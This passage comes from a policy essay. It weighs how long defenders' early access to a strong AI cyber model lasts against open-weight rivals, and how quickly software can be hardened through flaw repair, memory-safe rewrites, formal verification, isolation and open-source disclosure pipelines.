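A weaker model can be more dangerous than its score suggests if it is cheap to run. A full-length run on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. Repeated attempts help when failure is partly due to chance. If a model succeeds in a tenth of its attempts, as Kimi K3 did on The Last Ones, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in seven attempts is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. But more attempts will not help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. On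 a real network, each failure may also alert the defenders.

Most of these studies also compare models with roughly the same tools, whereas attackers can choose their own. Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, describes how Niels Provos replicated findings from models like Mythos by running Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and access to files, and organises its work. AISLE claims to have matched or beaten Mythos Preview's findings in some open-source code using widely available models and its own harnesses. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model on its own materially understates the risk.

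Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 two months before it announced Mythos Preview. If a harness generally closes the gap between the two models, the members of Glasswing had little or no head start in finding flaws, because outsiders could already have found the same ones with Opus 4.6. But replicating a published finding is easier than making it. A better harness also helps the stronger model, so the gap may remain. The head start ends when attackers can do what Mythos Preview did in April, and a better harness brings that date forward.

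### The head start of Mythos Preview

Adding each lag to 7 April gives a rough date on which attackers should have had a model as good as Mythos Preview:

| Measure | Lag | Head start ends |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general capability at release | About 2–6 months | June–October 2026 |
| Epoch AI, general capability | 4 months | August 2026 |
| CAISI, cyber skill | 4.3 months | Mid-August 2026 |
| CAISI, overall capability | 6 months | October 2026 |
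| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 4–5 months | August–September 2026 |
| AISI, The Last Ones | Nearly 7 months | Around the start of November 2026 |
| Barry, cyber index | 6–7 months | October–November 2026 |
| AISI, open models of 2025 | 6–10 months | October 2026–February 2027 |
| Anthropic's forecast of June | 8–14 months from April | December 2026–June 2027 |

Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months from June is the longest, partly because it concerns many other developers. A single open-weight release is enough to give attackers the capability, so the head start could end well before then.

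The other rows may understate the head start because they assume that open-weight developers would take as long to match Mythos Preview as they took to match earlier models. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend at exploitation. If the earlier models were roughly on trend and open-weight developers improved at the usual pace, they would need those seven months on top of their normal lag of 4 to 7 months. The head start in exploit writing would then last 11 to 14 months, until March to June 2027. AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

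Later events suggest that they caught up faster than this. *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in June, Z.ai's chief executive forecast a Mythos-class GLM model before the first quarter of 2027. If Lambert is right about GLM-5.3, the company beat that forecast by months and the head start lasted a little under five months, until the end of August. If GLM-5.3 fell short, the next candidate is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Claude Fable 5.1's general score in November, almost seven months after Mythos Preview was announced. However, matching a general score does not prove equal cyber skill.

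The best estimate is therefore that the head start in writing exploits lasted five to seven months. The head start in finding flaws was probably shorter. If GLM-5.3 ended the head start, an organisation that joined Glasswing in early June had only about three months. That is enough time for the useful repairs that a defenders-first policy needs, but far too little to meet a condition that takes years, unless something stops open-weight developers from releasing models.

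### What would lengthen or shorten it

The next head start could easily be shorter. GLM-5.3 appeared 59 days after GLM-5.2 and, according to noze, used the same base model. Its gains came from further training, including practice on cyber tasks in controlled environments. If developers can add this much skill without building a new base model, they can catch up in weeks once they know what to train for.

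Distillation (training one model on another's outputs) could also shorten the head start, but it probably works less well for exploits. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on them. This may be because closed models often refuse to write exploits for the public, leaving few examples to copy. In that case, strong safeguards and vetted access would lengthen the head start as well as block direct misuse. Better protection against theft and a longer delay before developers publish open weights would also help, although Z.ai's delay added only two weeks.

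Developers have the most control over when the head start begins. A company can let defenders use a model while still testing it internally, and each month of earlier access adds a month to the head start if the public release date and rivals' progress stay the same. Giving more defenders access on the first day would give a head start to organisations that would otherwise have none, though it would not delay attackers.

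## What it takes to harden software

Five to seven months is long enough for some kinds of hardening and far too short for others. A system can be hardened in one sense and still weak in others. People who call a system hardened may mean that someone has found and fixed many of its flaws, that whole classes of flaw can no longer occur in it, or that a break-in would do little damage.

### When a repair lowers the risk

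The value of fixing flaws one by one depends on how many are left, how fast new code adds more, and how likely attackers are to find the same flaws as defenders.

The earlier example began with 1,000 serious flaws, of which defenders removed a share *r* of 10% each month, but it left out flaws introduced by new code. If programmers add *a* flaws a month, *N* flaws become *N*(1 − *r*) + *a* after one month, and the total eventually settles at *a*/*r*. With 20 new flaws a month, about 430 remain after one year and 260 after two, but the total never drops below 200. To reach the target of 50, defenders would have to remove more than 40% a month or programmers would have to add fewer than five.

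A simple calculation shows why partial repair may protect so little until near the end. Suppose an attacker's search has a 1% chance of turning up any given flaw. The chance of finding at least one is then 1 − 0.99^*N*. A stronger model might raise the 1% to 5%:

| Flaws left | Attacker finds at least one (1% per flaw) | Attacker finds at least one (5% per flaw) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
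| 390 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 87% | over 99.9% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |

The stronger attacker is as likely to succeed against 10 flaws as the weaker one is against 50. Defenders do better than this if they remove the easy flaws first.

Because a published patch also helps attackers, a repair can do harm for a while. The security researcher Eric Rescorla worked out in 2004 when disclosure is worthwhile. In the notation of Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, *C*<sub>pub</sub> is the cost of break-ins after a flaw becomes public, *C*<sub>priv</sub> is the cost of secret attacks before that, and *p* is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw. A finder who discloses the flaw causes *C*<sub>pub</sub> for certain. If the finder keeps quiet, the expected cost is *p*(*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>). Disclosure is therefore better only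 if

*p* > *C*<sub>pub</sub> ÷ (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>).

If *C*<sub>pub</sub> and *C*<sub>priv</sub> are equal, *p* has to exceed 50%. If machines update so quickly that *C*<sub>pub</sub> is only a tenth of *C*<sub>priv</sub>, *p* has to exceed only about 9%. A company that runs software on its own servers can fix every copy before the flaw becomes public, so fixing it nearly always helps. Rescorla accepted that the calculation changes when a vendor can fix a flaw without disclosing it, and also when attackers are already using the flaw, because disclosure then has an immediate benefit.

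### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla estimated *p* from a US government database of vulnerabilities. If searchers are using up a limited stock of flaws, they should find fewer in a given release as it ages. Rescorla followed Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no reliable decline in any of them. Pooling 1,391 flaws from many programs did produce a decline, but the pooled data exaggerated it. Even then, the fitted curve implied that half the flaws would remain undiscovered after nearly three years. The supply of severe flaws shrank slightly more slowly than that of the rest. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort people were putting into finding flaws, and suggested moving some of that effort to recovery and faster patching.

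The calculation assumes that searchers find flaws in random order. On a cryptography mailing list, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that people tend to find the same bugs, which would make *p* much higher. Rescorla replied that the question was open and that researchers had not studied it enough.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had kept. The exploits lasted an average of 6.9 years before someone else publicly disclosed the flaw, and about 5.7% of a stockpile became public in a year. If *p* is 5.7%, disclosure is worthwhile only if secret attacks do over 16 times as much damage as public ones. Over seven years, however, *p* rises to about a third, and secret attacks need to do only twice as much damage. *Taking Stock* (2017), by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher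 Morris, used public bug records instead and estimated that 15–20% of flaws had a second, independent discoverer within a year.

OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first, provides better evidence that flaws do run out. *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) tracked fifteen versions over seven and a half years. At the end of that period, 61% of the code still dated from before it, as did 62% of the reported flaws. People reported these old flaws less and less often, though the median one still lasted at least 2.6 years. With more data, *Milk or Wine* found that the decline started later and was slower than *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated.

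*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues) extended the study to 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable, but today's developers did not necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. In the model's terms, the stock of old vulnerabilities shrank, but *a* did not fall.

All these studies count reports, which depend on how hard people look for flaws as well as on how many there are. Rescorla could not measure that effort. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, looked at 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla's software, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Apache Tomcat. For Mozilla and Tomcat, the number of fixes rose and fell with the number of people working on them. A falling count may therefore mean only that people have stopped looking.

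### What AI changes in the model

AI probably raises *p*, because attackers and defenders can now run similar models over the same code. Five scans by defenders would miss a flaw about 3% of the time if the model finds it in half of its scans, but 90% of the time if the model finds it in one scan out of fifty. Repairs made with Mythos Preview are therefore most useful against attackers with a model about as good, since those attackers would find the same easy flaws. The repairs do much less about flaws that rarely turn up, or that only a stronger model would notice. Rescorla suspected that human searchers similarly rediscover a few obvious flaws and hardly reduce the large remainder.

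A good reason to give defenders access to a model first is that their first thorough scan lets them fix the flaws that the next person with that model would most likely find. The scan is most useful before attackers have the model. Such models also weaken the case for keeping quiet about a flaw, because somebody else's model may soon find it.

But AI raises *C*<sub>pub</sub>, the cost of publishing a fix. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits in Epoch AI's test, and Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs of the same ability. If *C*<sub>pub</sub> grows faster than *p*, a repair can become less worthwhile even though AI made the flaw easier to find. The remedy is to install fixes sooner after they are published.

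Defenders can now also remove a larger share *r* of the flaws each month. Josh Aas of the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), a nonprofit that runs a project to promote memory-safe software, doubts that human researchers could reduce vulnerabilities more effectively than AI models now do. But in ISRG's *Vulnerabilities and Best Practices in an LLM World* (2026), he leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

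### Firefox after the 271 repairs

Firefox is the best public test of whether AI will eventually run out of flaws to find in a piece of software, because Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, publishes its fixes, and had already spent years securing the browser.

Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 Firefox security bugs a month in 2025, 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026, and 423 in April, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. The 423 include 271 that Mythos Preview found and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150, and 41 that outsiders reported. Mozilla found the other 111 itself, about a third with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older techniques such as fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes.

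Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. One of the bugs it fixed in this period was 20 years old. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a similar find in Chrome, a bug more than 13 years old that could have let an attacker read files on the user's computer. Ordinary searching had clearly missed serious flaws for years. But Mozilla gives a high rating to most signs of memory corruption without checking whether an attacker could use them, so the rating does not mean that it had a working exploit. An attacker also usually needs several flaws to take over the browser.

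In *The zero-days are numbered*, its announcement of the repairs, Mozilla concluded optimistically that the "defects are finite". It argued that people design browsers in modules they can understand, so the bugs should be understandable too. Attackers used to gain an advantage by spending months of expert work on a single flaw that machines would miss. That advantage shrinks if machines can find everything experts can.

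If the stock of undiscovered bugs is running out, later searches should find fewer. The published counts do not show a decline, though they are hard to compare because, until the autumn, Mozilla's advisories grouped many internally found bugs into a few entries. Cybersecurity Help's bulletin on the November 2025 release, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Mozilla Firefox* (2025), lists 16 entries. Its bulletins list 41 for April 2026 (Cybersecurity Help) and 42 for June (Cybersecurity Help). Mozilla's own advisories list 63 for July and 58 for August.

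In each of the summer advisories, three or four entries bundle several flaws together, and most of the others credit outside researchers. These researchers are the closest visible stand-in for attackers, and they found more flaws after the large round of repairs in April than before it. More of them were probably searching, with better tools, so the number of remaining flaws may still have fallen. But the repairs left enough flaws in Firefox for outsiders to keep finding them.

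By October, Mozilla was publishing a separate entry for each bug, as its *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026) explains. Firefox 159, about two weeks later, had 167 fixes, according to TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026). Mozilla has said that the three bundles in April's Firefox 150 held 316 bugs. With the other 38 entries, the total was about 354 for a release that covered roughly four weeks, or nearly 90 a week, compared with a little over 80 a week for Firefox 159. The comparison is rough, and two releases are not enough to establish a trend, but the rate had not clearly fallen in six months.

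A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, has since identified another 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). That is far fewer than the earlier 271, which could mean that fewer flaws remain or that OpenAI searched less. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn that official vulnerability counts are not a reliable measure of security, partly because vendors need not list the flaws they find themselves.

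Comparing independent searches would be a better test of whether a program is running out of flaws. If one team finds 200 flaws, another finds 100, and 50 are on both lists, the program probably has about 200 × 100 ÷ 50 = 400. If repeated searches gave smaller and smaller estimates, the number of flaws would be falling. But two similar models would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low.

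Repair on this scale takes a lot of engineering work. More than 100 people contributed code to the spring effort. Security fixes now take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering work, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞* (何, 2026). The head of Firefox, Ajit Varma, thinks AI is moving fast enough for engineers to repair flaws before attackers use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned that the surge in discovered flaws could cause more outages if companies handle it badly.

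The most lasting gain may come from checking new code. Mozilla planned to have its models scan each change as programmers submit it, which would lower both *a* and the level at which the stock settles. But AI could also raise *a*. Mozilla warned that as AI writes more of a program, people may no longer understand it, and that the complexity of its bugs may grow faster than models' ability to find them.

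### Removing a class of flaw

Some changes stop a type of mistake from mattering at all, so defenders don't have to find every example of it.

Firefox runs each website's code in a sandbox, a process with few rights, while a more privileged process handles files and settings. Researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behaviour. Rather than repair each case, Mozilla froze prototypes in the privileged process by default. It later used AI models that did not exist when it made this change. They tried to escape this way many times, and the frozen prototypes stopped them.

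Memory errors, such as the overflow in the invented database server, are the largest class of vulnerability that engineers know how to remove. In C and C++, the programmer has to check the length of an input. Memory-safe languages such as Rust, Go and Java have these checks built in, so an overlong name causes an error instead of giving the attacker control. The error may still stop the server, and the checks don't detect whether the program shows records to the wrong customer.

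Microsoft has attributed about 70% of the vulnerabilities it patches to memory errors. Collicutt's *Categorizing OpenBSD Bugs* found less than half that share in a small, informal sample from OpenBSD. Switching to a memory-safe language would therefore remove most of the flaws in some products but only a minority in others.

Switching to a memory-safe language is easiest when writing new code. Android's developers reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of the system's vulnerabilities to 24% in about six years. They had mostly left the old code alone and written more of the new code in safe languages. This worked because flaws are concentrated in recent code, while people gradually find and fix those in older code. Stronger models may weaken the case for leaving old code alone, since they are now finding flaws that survived in it for decades.

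Old code is much harder to replace. Mozilla helped create Rust but says it cannot stop everything to rewrite decades of C++. AI could make such rewrites more practical. In 2024 DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) to automate the work. *The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry, proposes a dedicated organisation that would use AI to move 100 million lines of critical open-source code to Rust by 2030.

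The main difficulty in translating C to Rust is gaining Rust's protections. A tool can convert the code line by line, but the result usually relies on Rust's "unsafe" mode, which permits some of the same dangerous operations. Full protection often requires redesigning how the parts of the program share memory. The new version must also behave like the old one, including any quirks that other software depends on. Engineers can run both versions on millions of inputs and compare the results, but they will miss differences on inputs they didn't try. A rewrite can also bring back logic errors that the old version's maintainers fixed years ago. Finally, somebody has to agree to maintain the new version.

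Small components that read untrusted data, such as images or fonts, are better early candidates for hardening than a whole browser. Attackers can reach them easily, they tend to have clear inputs and outputs, and engineers can replace them one at a time.

### What a proof covers

In formal verification, engineers write a precise statement of what a program should do, called a specification, and a mathematical proof that the code always does it. A computer checks every step of the proof. Testing a database server with a million names shows only that those names are harmless, while a proof can cover every name that anyone could send.

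The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps other programs apart and controls what each may use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code matched its specification. The project took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying a program of ten million lines would take about 23,000 person-years, so engineers have mostly used formal verification for small, critical components.

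AI could sharply cut the cost of verifying software, because a small checking program can accept or reject a proof regardless of who wrote it, whereas a human has to review an AI model's patch. Early results on software were poor. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025) tested models on 189 small programming tasks, and the best general-purpose model produced a valid proof of its code's correctness in only 3.6% of single attempts. Models have since become much better at mathematics. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman argues that their skill at proofs can be used to verify software on a scale that people could not manage, and he says in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI has begun training models to write "superhumanly secure code". Neither claim is yet evidence that a large, existing system can be verified at a reasonable price.

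A proof guarantees only the properties in the specification. A proof that a database server never writes outside its memory rules out buffer overflows, but it doesn't stop a thief with an administrator's password or an employee who gives every customer access to every record. Someone has to decide which properties to specify, and an AI model that writes both the specification and the proof may write a valid proof of the wrong property.

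Proofs also depend on assumptions about the layers beneath the code. The original seL4 proof assumed that the compiler, the hardware and some low-level code worked correctly, and it did not rule out attacks that infer secrets from how long an operation takes. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler on some processors. Similarly, verified encryption software offers no protection once someone breaks the cipher it implements. A stronger AI model can still look for an assumption that is false on a particular machine, even though it can't find an exception to a valid proof.

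### Limiting the damage

Defenders can also assume that attackers will get in somewhere and design systems to limit what they can do once inside. This works even when nobody knows where the flaws are.

Isolation separates the parts of a system so that an attacker who controls one part doesn't automatically control the others. Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access they need. If a database server can't reach a company's payment system, an attacker who takes over the server still can't issue payments. These measures also help against intruders who don't need a software flaw. Brockman notes that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they combined unknown flaws with login details that had leaked onto the internet. Patches would not have stopped those logins from working. Anthropic recommends basic controls such as multi-factor authentication and tighter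 default settings partly because they improve security without relying on any one patch arriving in time.

AI can also help with this work. Brockman asked a publicly available model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to assess a simple personal website. In about 15 minutes it listed 13 issues, most of them settings or outdated parts, and it fixed them over the next hour. It removed one insecure code library entirely. The site is a very small system with one owner, but removing unneeded software is useful almost anywhere because it leaves less code to patch.

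If layers of isolation fail independently, each one multiplies the attacker's difficulty. An attacker with a 20% chance of breaking each of three layers has a 0.8% chance of breaking all of them. If a better model raises the chance to 50% per layer, the attacker's chance of breaking all three rises to 12.5%, about 16 times as high. Layers are less independent than they look if they share code or passwords, or if one model is good at breaking all of them. Several of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla found with AI and described were sandbox escapes, and one got around a separate barrier that Mozilla had built to contain third-party code.

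Verification and isolation work well together, because a small verified barrier can protect a large amount of ordinary software. In a DARPA programme in the 2010s, engineers used seL4 to separate the systems of an unmanned helicopter. They gave professional attackers control of a less critical part of its computer, and the attackers could not get from there to the flight controls. The engineers had not needed to prove the rest of the software correct.

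Disconnecting a machine from the internet, as with the water controller mentioned earlier, is stronger still, and it can protect old equipment whose maker no longer issues patches. But staff may then need to visit the site for work they used to do remotely, and they may quietly reconnect the machine to save time. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, spread on USB drives to computers that had no internet connection.

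Backups and manual operation limit the loss when other defenses fail. In 2017 the NotPetya malware destroyed most of the computers of the shipping company Maersk, including nearly every copy of the directory that controlled its network. As Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018, one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken it offline. A company can get the same protection deliberately by keeping a copy that nobody can reach over the network. When attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, workers restored it within hours by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. That requires equipment with manual controls and staff who still know how to use them. Neither measure helps with stolen secrets, because the thief still has a copy.

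### Cost, speed and durability

| Approach | Cost | Speed | Against a stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing flaws | High and continuing | Often days or weeks per flaw, plus the patch gap | Weak where the new model finds what the old one missed |
| Memory-safe languages | Moderate for new code, high for old | Immediate for new code, years for large old systems | Strong against memory errors, no help with most others |
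| Formal verification | Very high without AI | Years for a small system without AI | Strong for the proved property while the assumptions hold |
| Isolation and least privilege | Mainly staff time and inconvenience | Days to months | Strong if the machine is truly disconnected, less so if software forms the barrier |
| Offline backups and manual operation | Storage, equipment and practice | Weeks to months | Strong for recovery, no help with stolen secrets |

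Most lasting improvements to software itself are slow to make. A laboratory that gives defenders a head start of five to seven months can expect them to repair many flaws, but to rewrite little code and verify almost no existing systems. Those repairs will help most against models of the same generation. If each new model finds another large batch of flaws, defenders will also need engineers who can keep devoting a quarter of their effort to security.

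Isolation and recovery are the exceptions, because an organisation can often have them within months and they lose less of their value when the next model arrives. They also don't require access to Mythos Preview. A utility could have disconnected its controllers and tested its backups before April 2026, but it was held back mostly by a lack of money and staff, and by habit. Delaying a model's release mainly gives such an organisation time to do familiar work, and that time is wasted unless somebody pays for the work. A browser maker, by contrast, can't disconnect its product from the internet, so it needs early access to the strongest models to find flaws, and years of redesign to reduce their number.

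## From a found flaw to a protected machine

A strong model gives defenders a list of suspected flaws. Somebody then has to confirm that each flaw is real (triage) and report it to the maintainers. The maintainers have to write and release a fix, and the owner of each affected machine has to install it. Whether early access reduces the number of flaws attackers can use therefore depends on how quickly people complete all five steps, however well the model searches.

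The best public record of these steps comes from Anthropic's own scan of open-source software, which it ran alongside Glasswing.

### Where the reports wait

By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 candidate flaws, 6,202 of which it rated serious (high or critical severity). Anthropic relied mainly on six outside security firms to check them. Of the 1,752 candidates rated serious that had been checked by then, 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were both real and serious. If the rest are confirmed as serious at the same rate, the 6,202 candidates contain nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

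Maintainers had patched 75 of the estimated 530 serious flaws reported to them. Another 827 had been confirmed, but Anthropic had not yet reported them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Many reports were still early in the 90 days that its disclosure policy allows. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic misses those patches unless Claude finds them in the code. And maintainers, many of them volunteers, already had more reports than they could handle, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

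The first reason has since expired. In May, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the company's figures for flaws of every severity to a security mailing list. Anthropic (2026) updated them on 2 November:

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
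| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The 90 days had run out for all 1,596 May reports by late August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those reports, about 60% of them would still have had no known patch in November. Some may not have needed one, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of its early reports unchecked, at the maintainers' request. Some of the others were fixed without an announcement. But the overload is clearly real, and it has not eased. The number of patches reached 421 in late August and grew by roughly 100 a month both before and after that, while the number of reports more than tripled.

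Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. That average presumably includes only flaws they have already patched. Most of the delay therefore seems to come before anyone starts on the fix.

Findings also queue at Anthropic before they reach maintainers. By November the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and confirmed 6,009, but only 1,862 reviewed findings had gone to maintainers. Some of the others duplicate flaws already known, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many of the rest. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic again names human checking as the bottleneck. Its new service, OSS Scanner, avoids the bottleneck by sending a project the model's reports without human review. The reports include proposed fixes, according to Gooding's *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers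 a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (2026).

This shortens Anthropic's queue by leaving maintainers to check the reports. Anthropic acknowledges on its *OSS Scanner* page that many projects are already overwhelmed, and says the service is for those that can keep up with verified reports. Even a capable project may have to reject many reports. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl had rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had nine left to assess. Curl is unusually well audited, so other projects may get more useful reports from the scanner.

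Some maintainers also received more than one report of the same flaw. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the total number of reports fell between October and November because many turned out to duplicate the company's other findings.

Anthropic plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A shorter deadline may lead maintainers to prioritize a report. But if they are already working as fast as they can, more flaws will become public before anyone has fixed them.

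### Disputed counts

In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier, an early sceptic, called it "weird" that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. He also flatly denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, but gave no evidence for this in the post.

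Coordinated disclosure requires Anthropic to keep unpatched flaws secret, but the company partly meets the objection with a public ledger. The ledger contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the full report on each finding. Once the disclosure period ends, Anthropic publishes the report so that anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. This stops the company from rewriting a finding afterwards, but it can't show that the thousands of unpublished findings are real.

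Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck has audited the ledger repeatedly. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 202 findings marked as fixed, in 113 projects, in September, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. By November the two figures were 217 and 629. Timing may explain part of the difference, because a finding appears in the ledger only after its disclosure period, which commonly runs about 45 days past the patch. But the 421 patches from August should nearly all have passed that point by November, so timing can't explain all of it. Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when Poireault (2026) reported the November audit in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

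The higher figure is probably closer to the truth. Garrity separately tracks entries in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and had found 442 that credit Anthropic. Maintainers usually publish an entry when they have a fix, so 217 looks too low.

Another of Garrity's criticisms rests on a misreading of the ledger. Anthropic marks a finding as a duplicate when it matches another of its own findings. When the number of duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670 in two months, Garrity took this as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. That worry is still reasonable, because in September the ledger showed 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) also compared the audit with Anthropic's data and concluded that the criticism is partly right.

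The audit also found that Claude had overrated the flaws. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic replies that maintainers apply rules specific to their projects, and that the outside firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude in 88% of cases. However, the 88% figure covers only findings that reached the ledger, and Anthropic reports serious flaws first, so it probably leaves out many that the firms downgraded. In May the firms confirmed as serious only 69% of the real flaws that Claude had rated serious. Claude does seem to overrate severity, which takes up maintainers' time when they are deciding what to fix first.

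Finally, Garrity found that attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws, and argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. That claim is hard to judge from the number alone. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) found in Microsoft's data that attackers use only a small share of published flaws. The count of exploited flaws also excludes any that defenders repair before attackers find them, which is what Glasswing is meant to achieve.

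VulnCheck sells information that helps companies decide which vulnerabilities to fix, so it benefits if customers distrust an AI company's own ratings. Anthropic sells the models that do the scanning. Both companies' counts are useful mainly because anyone can compare them with the ledger.

### Firms that repair their own code

Companies fix flaws much faster in software they control. Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic offered to business customers in the spring, scans a company's code and proposes repairs. In its first three weeks, customers used it with the older Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is about 700 a week, compared with about 23 a week in the open-source projects on Anthropic's dashboard.

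The comparison isn't quite fair, because Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were or how many companies took part. But the companies had advantages. The engineers who receive a report work for the owner of the code, who can order them to fix the flaw that day. Nobody has to convince a stranger that the flaw is real, negotiate a publication date or wait for a volunteer to find time. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, although "issues" may include much smaller problems than vulnerabilities.

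Glasswing's partners seem to have found far more flaws than the open-source scan did. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports Anthropic's figure of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, from a survey of only some partners. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these were repaired. Cornelißen points out that outsiders can't see what companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. The open-source figures therefore make Glasswing as a whole look worse than it is. They do fairly represent the software that everybody shares and few people are paid to maintain, and much commercial software contains such code.

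### Years of repairs

Based on the September counts, maintainers would need roughly four to eight years to fix the nearly 3,900 serious open-source flaws projected in May. If they fix 202 flaws in five months, fixing 3,900 would take 3,900 ÷ 202 × 5, or about 97 months. At 421 fixes in five months, it would take about 46 months.

This estimate is only an illustration. The work could take longer, since the 3,900 flaws are all serious while the fixes include minor ones, and the scan keeps finding more. But the count of fixes leaves out unannounced patches and includes the first weeks, when Anthropic had sent few reports. At the later pace of about 100 fixes a month, the work would take a little over three years. Maintainers also may not need to fix everything, since attackers concentrate on a few flaws. If maintainers could tell which ones, they could fix those first and get most of the benefit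 early.

With any of these corrections, repairing the flaws would still take much longer than the five to seven months of Mythos Preview's head start. At 100 fixes a month, maintainers would repair 500 to 700 flaws in that time, or 13–18% of the projected 3,900. The earlier invented example assumed that defenders remove a tenth of the remaining flaws each month, but the open-source figure is nearer 2.5%.

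A longer head start would help in proportion, but a laboratory might gain as much by doubling the number of engineers able to review reports and write fixes as by waiting twice as long. So far the largest offer of help is in model use. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software, on top of $4 million in direct donations. Credits pay for more scanning and draft patches, but not for a maintainer's time to read them.

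### The race after a patch

Owners used to have weeks to install a published fix before someone used it to build an exploit. The WannaCry worm of 2017 appeared 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. The security company Mandiant studied 25 such flaws in 2020 and found that 16 had taken a month or more to exploit.

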